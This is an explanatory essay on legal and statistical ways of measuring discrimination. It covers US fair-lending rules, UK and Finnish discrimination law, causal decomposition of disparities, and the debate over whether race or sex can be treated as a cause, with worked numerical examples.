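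The administration also wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers send the EEOC annual reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without these reports, outsiders would find it harder to calculate even a raw disparity.

The CFPB's rule faces at least two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed theirs in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer).

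States can also apply their own laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules against discrimination. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators have passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing. A state regulator may therefore object to an indirect effect that the CFPB would ignore.

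### Direct and indirect discrimination in UK law

The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule or practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. These categories resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact, but Sargeant and Magnusson stress that direct discrimination is much broader than disparate treatment.

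A claimant does not have to prove a hostile motive, and an employer cannot escape liability by using an exact proxy, a criterion that corresponds perfectly to a protected characteristic. UK courts have treated the state retirement age as a proxy for sex because it used to differ between men and women. A program that gave worse terms to people below that age could discriminate directly even if it had no field for sex. In a causal diagram, retirement status would be a mediator, so the legal meaning of "direct" is wider than the statistical one.

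UK law provides no general defense for direct discrimination, however good the reason, but it makes specific exceptions. For example, insurers may use some protected characteristics if they rely on sound actuarial data, and lenders may consider age.

An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a store that sets a minimum height so that all employees can reach high shelves. The rule excludes more women than men. A court would weigh the store's need against the harm to women and consider alternatives, such as providing a stepladder.

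To connect these rules with prediction models, Sargeant and Magnusson separate true differences from estimation error. Let p be a person's true chance of defaulting on a loan, p̂ the model's estimate, and L the features that count as legitimate. Conditional estimation parity requires the average error to be the same in both groups:

E(p̂ − p | x1, L) = E(p̂ − p | x0, L)

Suppose that among applicants with the same income and debts, 10 percent of group x0 and 14 percent of group x1 would default, but the model predicts 10 and 20 percent. Of the 10-point gap in predictions, 4 points are a true difference and 6 are error. On this account, the lender may be able to defend the 4 points but is exposed to liability for the 6.

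A lender can estimate a group's average error by comparing predicted and actual defaults, but only for people who received loans. The measure also requires someone to choose the legitimate features first.

A Finnish tribunal made such a choice in 2018, under a law similar to the UK's. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. It scored applicants by how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age or place of residence, and did not ask about income. The tribunal accepted the aim of assessing creditworthiness but not the bank's method. It said the bank should have considered facts such as the man's income, debts, assets and employment. It rejected place of residence because the bank had not shown that an area's average was evidence of one resident's ability to repay. It said age might be relevant for young applicants. The tribunal ordered the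 bank to stop the practice or face a fine.

Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that the tribunal placed sex outside the true process behind repayment because EU law forbids its use in financial services. A legal ban does not change whether sex predicts default, so it is clearer to ask separately whether a factor is predictive and whether the law permits its use.

### Legal causes and statistical effects

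The bank would have approved the Finnish applicant if he had been a woman. His sex therefore meets the basic legal test of causation, under which an act or characteristic is a cause if the result would not have occurred "but for" it. Lawyers then ask whether that cause was substantial enough to make someone legally responsible.

A statistical effect usually describes a population, whereas a court often has to decide what happened to one person. Suppose a company hires 25 percent of applicants from x1 and would hire 30 percent if it treated them as members of x0, a direct effect of −5 percentage points. If the company's bias helps nobody in x1, then of every 75 applicants it rejects from that group, 5 were rejected because of their group and 70 would have been rejected anyway. The figures are evidence that the company discriminates, but an individual claimant would need further evidence, such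 as a comparison with a similar applicant who got the job.

The two approaches can also concern different causes. In a UK claim of indirect discrimination, the claimant has to link the employer's practice to the disadvantage. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that the claimant does not have to explain why the practice affects the group more. But a statistician estimating the indirect effect of race needs to know which mediators race affects and how those mediators affect the decision.

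Courts also treat causation less formally. Sargeant and Magnusson note that a correlation alone does not establish a legal cause in the UK, but that judges have been flexible about what does. Judges are used to working out why people made complicated decisions, and the basis for an algorithm's decision may be easier to examine than a manager's reasons.

### Factors that earlier discrimination has shaped

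The hardest cases involve a factor that matters for the job but differs between groups because of earlier discrimination. Suppose a shipyard hires only certified welders. Until recently, the local college refused to train members of x1, so 60 percent of applicants from x0 have the certificate, compared with 30 percent from x1.

One argument for allowing the requirement is that a bad weld endangers a ship's crew, whatever the reason the welder lacks training. The shipyard also did not exclude anyone from the college, and it cannot undo that exclusion by hiring people who cannot weld. Judging each institution by its own conduct also shows what each one needs to change. Arnold and colleagues take this approach to isolate disparities that a change in bail decisions might reduce.

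The argument against this is that a rejected applicant suffers twice from the college's wrong. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this compounding a prior injustice, and argued in 2020 that the US constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids it. The harm can also continue, because people the shipyard rejects gain no experience, which gives the next employer a reason to reject them. The gap then persists even though every employer in the chain can truthfully blame an earlier one.

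Part of the dispute is factual. If the college had trained members of x1 but its examiners had unfairly failed good welders among them, the certificate would understate their skill. Even someone who cared only about safe ships would then have a reason to distrust it. It also matters how quickly an employer could train people instead. A shipyard that could train capable applicants in six weeks has a weaker case for relying on the certificate than one that needs skilled welders tomorrow.

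Courts decide some of these questions without assigning blame for the past. In Griggs, the Court recognized that Black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools, but it decided the case on whether the job called for a diploma. An employer can keep a requirement that the job calls for, even if earlier discrimination explains why fewer people in one group meet it. This leaves open the moral question of whether employers, taxpayers or the people excluded should bear the burden of past discrimination.

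### Causal decomposition analysis

Causal decomposition analysis, a method from health disparities research that the epidemiologist John Jackson introduced in 2021, makes such judgments part of the calculation. It estimates how much a disparity would shrink if an intervention equalized one factor across groups. M now stands for that factor, called the point of intervention, rather than for misconduct potential as in the bail study. Y is now an outcome, such as whether a patient's blood pressure remains too high.

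The analyst sorts the other variables into three lists. The examples come from Jackson and colleagues' study of high blood pressure, in which M is whether a doctor intensifies a patient's treatment.

| List | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-allowable covariates, A_Y | Differences that do not count toward the disparity in outcomes | Age, sex |
| Intervention-allowable covariates, A_M | Acceptable reasons for giving people different values of M | Current blood pressure, other illnesses, existing medication |
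| Non-allowable covariates, N | Factors needed to estimate the effect of M, but not acceptable reasons for a difference | Type of insurance, neighborhood deprivation |

The calculation imitates an experiment in which researchers enroll members of x0 and x1 with the same mix of ages and sexes, then randomly divide each group into two arms. In the first arm, doctors treat everyone as usual. In the second, they treat members of x0 as usual but give each member of x1 the treatment of a randomly chosen member of x0 with the same allowable characteristics.

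Let θ0 and θ1 be the groups' average outcomes in the first arm, and θ1* the average outcome for x1 in the second. The original disparity is θ1 − θ0, the reduction is θ1 − θ1*, and the disparity that remains is θ1* − θ0. The data determine θ1* through the formula

θ1* = Σ E(Y | x1, m, n, a_M, a_Y) × P(m | x0, a_M, a_Y) × P(n | x1, a_M, a_Y) × P(a_M | x1, a_Y) × P(a_Y)

The sum runs over all values of the variables, and P(a_Y) is the mix of ages and sexes in a chosen reference population. Only the second term, the treatment pattern, comes from x0.

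A hypothetical clinic shows how much the lists can matter. The clinic intensifies treatment for 20 percent of moderate cases and 60 percent of severe cases in x0, and for 10 percent of moderate cases and 40 percent of severe cases in x1. Severe cases make up 20 percent of patients in x0 and 50 percent in x1. Intensifying treatment lowers every patient's chance of uncontrolled blood pressure by 20 percentage points.

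Overall, the clinic intensifies treatment for 28 percent of x0 and 25 percent of x1. Raising x1's overall rate to 28 percent would reduce the disparity by 0.6 points. A Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition typically compares overall rates in this way. But if severity is an acceptable reason for treatment, x1 should be treated at the same rates as equally sick members of x0. That would mean treating 40 percent of x1, which would reduce the disparity by 15 × 0.2 = 3 points.

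Separate lists also solve a problem with ordinary regression. Insurance may affect both a patient's treatment and their later blood pressure, so an analyst has to adjust for it to estimate the effect of treatment. In a single regression, that adjustment could cause included-variable bias. With separate lists, the analyst can adjust for insurance without treating it as a good reason for unequal care.

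The method makes six assumptions:

1. Both groups include people of every age and sex in the reference population.
2. Enrolling people in the imagined study would not change their outcomes.
3. For every combination of allowable characteristics found in x1, there are comparable members of x0.
4. Among members of x1 with the same recorded characteristics, those who received different values of M would have had the same outcomes on average under the same value.
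5. Members of x1 with each combination of characteristics have some chance of receiving every value of M that the intervention might give them.
6. A given value of M leads to the same outcome whether it arises naturally or through the intervention.

The fourth is probably the hardest to defend. For example, doctors might intensify treatment more often for patients they think will take their pills, and medical records may not show this.

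Jackson and colleagues compare 13 ways of estimating θ1*, using weights, regressions or both. In simulations with 5,000 people and a binary outcome, 95 percent intervals from a simple linear version contained the true value only 72 percent of the time, because that version assumed treatment worked equally well at all blood pressures. Intervals from the more flexible versions contained it about 94 to 96 percent of the time.

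### Treatment for high blood pressure

The hypertension study covers 79,898 visits by 25,287 Black and White patients to a Johns Hopkins primary care network between 2018 and 2022. All the patients had high blood pressure at the visit and at two or more visits in the previous year. The researchers recorded whether a doctor started a drug, raised a dose or added a new type of drug within two weeks, and the patient's blood pressure about six months later. They used Black patients as the reference population.

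| Measure | Black patients compared with White patients | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intensified treatment, given all allowable covariates | 1.9 points lower | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| Systolic blood pressure, given age and sex | 2.8 mm Hg higher | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| Uncontrolled blood pressure, given age and sex | 5.5 points higher | 4.3 to 6.6 |

Equalizing treatment would hardly change the disparities. The 13 estimates of the reduction in uncontrolled blood pressure range from zero to 0.2 points, and none of their intervals includes a reduction of more than 0.6 points. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in treatment. If 1.9 more of every 100 Black patients received intensified treatment, and it worked for all of them, the 5.5-point disparity would fall by only 1.9 points.

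The study measures only what would happen if Black patients received treatment at the same rates as White patients with similar medical needs, so its result does not mean that treatment is ineffective. Intensifying treatment for many more patients of both races might improve their health considerably.

### Gap-closing estimands and selection into treatment

Other methods make different hypothetical changes to M. The sociologist Ian Lundberg's gap-closing estimand is the gap that would remain if people in both groups received M according to a rule the researcher specifies. If everyone received the same value m, the remaining gap would be

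E(Y(m) | x1) − E(Y(m) | x0)

Here Y(m) is a person's potential outcome under that value of M.

Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, argue that methods of this kind combine mechanisms that researchers should separate. For a yes-or-no factor such as a college degree, let δ = Y(1) − Y(0) be the amount a person would gain from it. They divide x0's lead in average income, E(Y | x0) − E(Y | x1), into four parts:

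| Part | Formula | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | E(Y(0) given x0) − E(Y(0) given x1) | Incomes would differ even if nobody had a degree |
| Prevalence | E(δ given x1) × [P(M = 1 given x0) − P(M = 1 given x1)] | More members of x0 have degrees |
| Effect | P(M = 1 given x0) × [E(δ given x0) − E(δ given x1)] | Degrees are worth more on average to x0 |
| Selection | Cov(M, δ given x0) − Cov(M, δ given x1) | In x0, degrees go more often to the people who gain most |

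Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with larger gains are more likely to have a degree. Yu and Elwert say that no earlier decomposition included this selection part.

Selection can produce an income gap by itself. Suppose everyone would earn $30,000 without a degree. In each group, half the people would earn $20,000 more with a degree and the other half would gain nothing. Half of each group goes to college. In x0, the people who go are exactly those who would gain, while in x1 chance determines who goes. Average income is then $40,000 in x0 and $35,000 in x1. The groups have the same college rate, the same average gain and the same income without a degree, so the baseline, prevalence and effect parts are all zero, and selection accounts for the whole $5,000 gap.

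Each part also corresponds to a step in a hypothetical intervention. The first step reassigns degrees at random within each group, which removes the selection part. The second gives x1 the same college rate as x0, which removes the prevalence part. The third takes degrees away from everyone, leaving only the baseline.

In the example, the first step closes the gap by lowering x0's average to $35,000, which would be a bad policy. A policy could instead close the gap by helping the members of x1 who would gain most from college to attend, which would raise x1's average to $40,000. Yu and Elwert suggest that better information for lower-income students might do this cheaply. In their data, they find that selection into college helps explain why children of richer parents later earn more.

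The division depends partly on how the researcher codes the factor. Relabeling "no degree" as the treatment would leave the prevalence and selection parts unchanged but alter the other two.

A second version of the method builds in a judgment about which differences are allowable. For example, a researcher could ask how racial differences in mortgage approval contribute to differences in home ownership among people with the same credit scores. Someone who regards credit scores as a product of past discrimination could instead use the first version, which does not adjust for them. Both versions assume that, given the recorded characteristics, no hidden factor influences both M (here, mortgage approval) and the outcome.

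### Levers for change

All three methods involve hypothetical changes to M, such as a treatment or a degree, but never to a person's race or sex. Group membership only determines whose outcomes the researcher averages. The methods therefore do not require a causal effect of membership, cross-world independence, or the absence of hidden common causes of membership and the outcome. Yu and Elwert see an advantage in avoiding effects of group membership, because those effects may be poorly defined.

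For the same reason, these methods cannot show that a decision-maker discriminated. A disparity may shrink when M changes even if nobody treated the groups differently. For instance, free blood pressure monitors might help Black patients more at a clinic that already gives everyone equal care. Conversely, changing an unequal practice can do little to reduce a disparity, as with treatment for the Johns Hopkins patients, but the inequality might still justify an investigation.

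An estimate also does not show that a policy would be legal. Causal decomposition analysis changes M only for x1, but a real program that selected people by race could itself be disparate treatment. The CFPB's 2026 rule also bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs, which serve groups with particular needs. A lender could instead try to change M for everyone, for example by offering all applicants help building savings.

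These methods can still provide evidence in a disparate-impact case if M is the employer's own practice. In the promotion example, replacing the diploma rule with the skills test would reduce the eligibility gap from 40 points to 10. This reduction is relevant to whether the diploma rule has an adverse impact and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The company would need separate evidence that the diploma or the test predicts good work.

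## The dispute over treating race or sex as a cause

The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity all depend on potential outcomes, such as the decision a Black applicant would have received as a White applicant. Some statisticians deny that this phrase has a definite meaning. Other scholars accept that researchers can change the race a decision-maker sees, but argue that this cannot isolate race from everything else in an application.

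### The manipulability objection

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that a cause must be something that could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, a view usually summarized as "no causation without manipulation". A patient can take a drug or go without it and is the same patient either way. Race is an attribute, and on Holland's account an attribute can change only if the person becomes someone else. What would have happened to a White person "as a Black person" is then undefined, and a statement that race caused a decision describes only an association.

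Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a further problem with timing. A treatment happens at a particular moment, and an analyst who wants its total effect should not adjust for anything it later affects. If the treatment is being born into a racial group, almost everything on a job application comes afterward, including schooling, speech and income. Imagining that someone's race changed at 23, with nothing else different, ignores how the previous 23 years would have gone. Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how Hillary Clinton's inauguration in January 2017 would have affected ridership on the Washington Metro. Clinton would first have had to win the election, and the events that led to her victory could have affected ridership too.

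### Perceptions, components and hypothetical interventions

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a way around both problems. In their approach, the unit of study is the decision-maker, and the treatment is the decision-maker's perception of a person's race. Researchers can change that perception, and because it begins at a definite moment, they can adjust for whatever happened earlier. Gaebler and colleagues later took the same approach in their study of prosecutors.

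The choice of moment can decide a court case. Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal lawsuit over how the sheriff's office in Alamance County, North Carolina, treated Latino drivers. The government's expert used 20,059 traffic stops to estimate how being Latino affected warnings, citations and arrests. In 2015 the judge found the evidence unsatisfactory, partly because it did not control for factors such as how drivers behaved toward the deputy. But a deputy may see the driver's ethnicity and act on it before the driver reacts, so controlling for the driver's behavior could cause included-variable bias.

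Greiner and Rubin's definition leaves out any disadvantage people bring to the encounter. They acknowledged that it depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

Other researchers reply by breaking race into parts. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described it in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks" that includes a person's name, dialect and neighborhood. Nobody can reassign the whole bundle, but a researcher can change one element and measure the effect.

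Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers interpret race coefficients similarly. Suppose a disease affects 20 percent of Black adults and 12 percent of White adults, and the 8-point gap falls to 3 points in a regression that adjusts for family and neighborhood income. On their reading, 3 points is the inequality that would remain if Black families and neighborhoods had the same incomes as White ones. The hypothetical change is to income rather than race, as in causal decomposition analysis. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that race would still affect health in the same way in a society where incomes had changed so much. This objection is serious for a national reform but much weaker for an experiment that changes the names on a few hundred résumés.

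*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies the component approach to exam questions. One SAT math question was about basketball, and about 27 percent more boys than girls answered it correctly. Suk and Lyu find it unclear what a girl would have answered "as a boy", so they ask instead what she would have answered with a typical boy's exposure to sports. The test's writers can learn from the answer what to change.

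Judea Pearl rejects Holland's rule altogether. According to Suk and Lyu, he holds that an intervention sets a variable to a value within a model, even if no one could carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can switch it off. The economist James Heckman similarly accused Holland of confusing the problem of defining an effect with the problem of estimating it from data.

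The moon example shows that a cause does not have to be under anyone's control. But a physicist can say exactly what a weaker lunar pull would involve. An analyst who changes the value of race in a model has to say whether that means changing a person's skin color, ancestry, upbringing or treatment by other people, and each answer gives a different effect.

### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann disputes the claim that changing perceived race isolates race. She does not think the main problem is that race is hard to change in practice. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white makeup and went around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gave him a free newspaper, and a bank lent him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The sketch changes perceived race, much as an audit study does.

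Kohler-Hausmann bases her argument on the constructivist theory of race, which holds that slavery, colonization, segregation and other historical practices created today's racial categories. On this theory, membership in a category consists partly of a certain social position and of what other people take membership to mean. If race were only a physical trait, like freckles, a researcher could vary it and hold everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann compares trying to do this with race to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions and language.

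Even identical qualifications may not be equivalent. Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a White applicant the same high-school diploma. An employer who knows that many Black neighborhoods have worse schools may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could specify that both applicants attended a well-known, mostly White school, but that would suggest something unusual about the Black applicant.

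Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make the same point about prosecutors. In their example, police arrest a Black person and a White person in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. Their files match, and neither has been arrested before. A prosecutor who knows the city would expect to find the Black arrestee in Brownsville but not the White one. If Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, the Black arrestee's clean record is also more surprising. Matching the files therefore gives the two people the same recorded facts but makes them differ in how unusual those facts are for someone of their race.

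Psychological research gives this account some support. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite one study in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did it. In another, people were more likely to classify someone in low-status clothes as Black. Distinctively Black names also lead people to make assumptions about class and criminal history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore reject the idea that a prosecutor perceives race and a criminal record separately and then combines them.

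If prosecutors charge 50 percent of White arrestees and 45 percent of Black arrestees whose files match, a conventional analysis would find discrimination against White people. But the prosecutors may give less weight to Black arrestees' records because they believe police arrest Black people too readily, and someone who considers that allowance fair would find no discrimination. By the same reasoning, equal charging rates could show that prosecutors had failed to make a fair allowance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend their view of what race is and of how decision-makers ought to treat people in light of it. They do not conclude that researchers should stop testing for discrimination.

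The objection applies more strongly to how researchers interpret an effect than to whether the effect exists. Changing "Black" to "White" in a file either changes a prosecutor's decision or does not, even if the change works by altering how the prosecutor reads the rest of the file. The potential outcome Y(x1, w) can depend on any combination of race and record, so the definition does not require them to make separate contributions. A lawyer could reply that reading the same record differently because of race is what disparate treatment means. That reply assumes that people with the same record deserve the same treatment, which is the kind of assumption Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want stated.

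They extend the argument to structural causal models, so Pearl's reply to Holland does not answer them. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar criticism to counterfactual fairness, which they say requires everything else about a person to stay the same. That description is inaccurate, because Kusner and colleagues allow every feature that group membership affects to change with it. Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask what exactly changes when a model sets race to a new value, and that question still needs an answer.

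### Counterfactual situation testing

One response is to let a person's other characteristics change along with the protected attribute. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, start from situation testing, a legal method that compares a complainant with similar people from both groups. In their example, a bank's algorithm considers only salary and account balance, and it rejects a woman who has a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have about the same salary and balance. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead take four steps:

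1. Use a structural causal model to infer the woman's noise terms from her record.
2. Change her sex in the model and recalculate everything it affects. As a man, she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.
3. Find a number of women close to her actual record, and the same number of men close to the recalculated one.
4. Compare the two groups' rejection rates.

The method found more cases of possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing in synthetic and real data. It found such cases even where the algorithm was counterfactually fair, because it compares groups of similar people rather than only the complainant with her counterfactual self.

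The method compares lower-paid women with higher-paid men, so almost any lender that considers salary will appear to discriminate. Finding more cases is therefore not evidence that the method is more accurate, and someone still has to decide whether a lender may use salary. Kohler-Hausmann objects to holding everything else equal, and the method avoids doing so. But it draws an arrow from sex to salary, which treats them as separate things, so it would not satisfy a constructivist who regards economic position as part of what sex or race is. The method also assumes that the model is correct and that no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

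### Causal abstraction

A causal model needs variables that someone could, at least in theory, change separately, a requirement philosophers call modularity. Constructivists argue that race and its components fail this requirement. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) responds by putting race and its components in different models.

They illustrate the idea with a bird trained to peck at red objects. Repainting a crimson object cyan also changes it from red to blue. Drawing a causal arrow from "red" to "crimson" would be a mistake, because the two words describe the same color at different levels of detail. One model can correctly attribute the pecking to the object's shade, and another to its broad color. A rule called an alignment connects the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The simpler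 model is a valid abstraction if changing any red shade to any blue one has the same effect on the bird.

For race, the detailed model might contain appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighborhood, and the simpler one only race. When an audit study replaces "Greg" with "Jamal", it changes race by changing one of its components. The requirement for a valid abstraction is hard to meet here, because a researcher could also change the race a résumé suggests by replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the new name lowered callbacks by 3 percentage points and the new university lowered them by 10, there would be no single effect of race until someone decided how to combine the two. According to Mossé and colleagues, whether race groups people in a way that consistently predicts their treatment is largely an empirical question.

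Researchers also have to choose a comparison that is relevant to fairness. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case, an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the first holds fixed the attraction to men and the second holds fixed the attraction to the same sex. Mossé and colleagues show how to state such a choice precisely, but leave the choice to further argument.

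Their framework can also express a different question, whether a person would have been treated worse if the social norms that make up race were different. Records from one society provide little evidence on this, because everyone in them lives under the existing norms.

### A family of race effects

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that critics and defenders of causal methods both wrongly assume that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. In Leavitt's account, actual or presumed descent determines who belongs to a racial category. A White person arrested in Brownsville is therefore unusual but still White, and a researcher can combine either race with any neighborhood.

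Suppose prosecutors charge 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville and 40 percent of people arrested on the Upper East Side, a wealthy and largely White part of Manhattan, regardless of the race stated in the file. Of the Black arrestees, 80 percent were arrested in Brownsville and 20 percent on the Upper East Side, and the shares are reversed for White arrestees. If the researcher holds neighborhood fixed, race has no effect. If neighborhood varies with race, prosecutors charge 56 percent of Black arrestees and 44 percent of White arrestees, a difference of 12 points.

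Let W stand for the other characteristics in the file, and let E be an average over decision-makers. The two effects are

All-else-equal effect = Σ c(w) × {E[Y(x1, w)] − E[Y(x0, w)]}

Within-race effect = Σ q1(w) × E[Y(x1, w)] − Σ q0(w) × E[Y(x0, w)]

The all-else-equal effect uses one set of weights, c, for both groups, while the within-race effect uses separate weights, q1 and q0, that reflect the characteristics typical of each group. Both compare how the same decision-makers would respond to different files, so neither requires anyone to change race.

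Leavitt proves that an experiment can estimate either effect if files are randomly assigned to decision-makers and every relevant kind of file appears. Researchers usually also make race independent of the other characteristics, so that a Brownsville file is as likely to describe a White person as a Black one. That step matters only because researchers usually take their weights from the experiment's design, and so estimate the all-else-equal effect without having chosen it. It does not make the estimate more credible.

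Leavitt demonstrates the difference with an experiment that Zárate and colleagues published in 2024. Hispanic adults across the US listened to a campaign speech by a fictional politician, introduced as either Josh Martin, who was White, or Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. Respondents then rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

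Leavitt's main comparison uses only the speeches that include some Spanish. The weights come from 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
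| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.60 and the Anglo candidate 0.50. The within-race effect is 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.15), while the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward candidates for being Hispanic in the way Hispanic candidates typically are, which includes speaking with a native accent.

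The ratings also fit a simpler description, that these voters like native-accented Spanish regardless of who speaks it. An analyst who treated accent as a mediator would report from the same table an indirect effect of about 0.11 and a direct effect of −0.01. The data fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice between them depends on whether speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic or a separate skill that Hispanic candidates more often have.

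When the speech was entirely in English, respondents did show a preference with language held fixed: perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20). The absence of an all-else-equal preference therefore applies to campaigning in Spanish, not to Hispanic voters in general.

Accent also affected which race people perceived. When the Anglo candidate spoke native-accented Spanish, 35 percent of respondents took him for Hispanic, compared with 8 percent when he spoke English, even though the introduction had stated his race. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people do not perceive race separately from other traits. It also gives reason for caution about audits that signal race only through a name. In a separate survey, people rated "Josué" as more foreign and more working-class than White names, so an employer who responds to such a name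 may be responding partly to presumed class.

The within-race effect can include too much. If members of one group more often carried weapons openly, a within-race estimate of police violence would include officers' reactions to the weapons. Leavitt's family of effects therefore also includes mixed effects, which hold some characteristics fixed and let others vary with race. A study of police force might hold weapons fixed and let clothing and neighborhood vary. Choosing which characteristics to hold fixed is the same problem as choosing allowable covariates, and Leavitt offers no general rule for it.

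### What happens to the direct, indirect and spurious parts

The 12-point charging gap between Black and White arrestees can be described in three ways, depending on how race relates to neighborhood. It is an indirect effect of race if race influences where people live and where police arrest them. It is spurious if race and neighborhood only share historical causes. It is part of the effect of race itself if neighborhood is part of what race is. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) argues that a causal diagram separating race from its confounders and mediators rests on an incorrect theory of race.

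| View of the cause | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only possible treatments are causes | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| The cause is perceived race | Effect of changing the perception | Merges with the spurious part | Differences already in the file |
| Components of race are causes | Effect of changing a signal, such as a name | Effect of changing a factor, such as income | No counterpart |
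| A hypothetical change of race is enough | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Race partly consists of the mediators | Response to matching records | Part of the effect of race | Survives for factors that are not part of race |

Direct effects are the least affected by this dispute, and defining them through perception makes them easier to estimate. In the earlier example of a company that penalizes believers, the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap were 10, 8 and 7.2 points. If the cause is what the manager believes about an applicant's religion, the applicant's education and location are already fixed when that belief takes effect. The direct part is still 10 points, but the indirect and spurious parts combine into a single 15.2-point part that reflects differences between the two groups' applications. The analyst no longer has to know where believers would have lived as nonbelievers,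 so the estimate does not need cross-world independence. It still requires a record of everything else the manager saw.

The perception-based definition is less useful for algorithms, because a program with no field for race passes any test that changes only race. An indirect effect would capture disadvantage that comes through the program's other inputs, but defining one requires either a hypothetical change of race or a change in specific factors such as income.

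If race partly consists of a mediator, estimates that hold that mediator fixed need a new description. In the COMPAS predictions, for example, Plečko and Bareinboim separated the direct effect of race from the effect through criminal record and current charge. A constructivist who thinks a criminal record is part of what race means, because it is partly a product of how society treats Black people, would combine the two into a single effect of 13.7 points. The spurious part, which arises through age and sex, would keep its meaning, since few people think of age as part of race. A court could still object to the direct effect alone if it held that defendants with equal records should receive equal scores, whatever produced the records.
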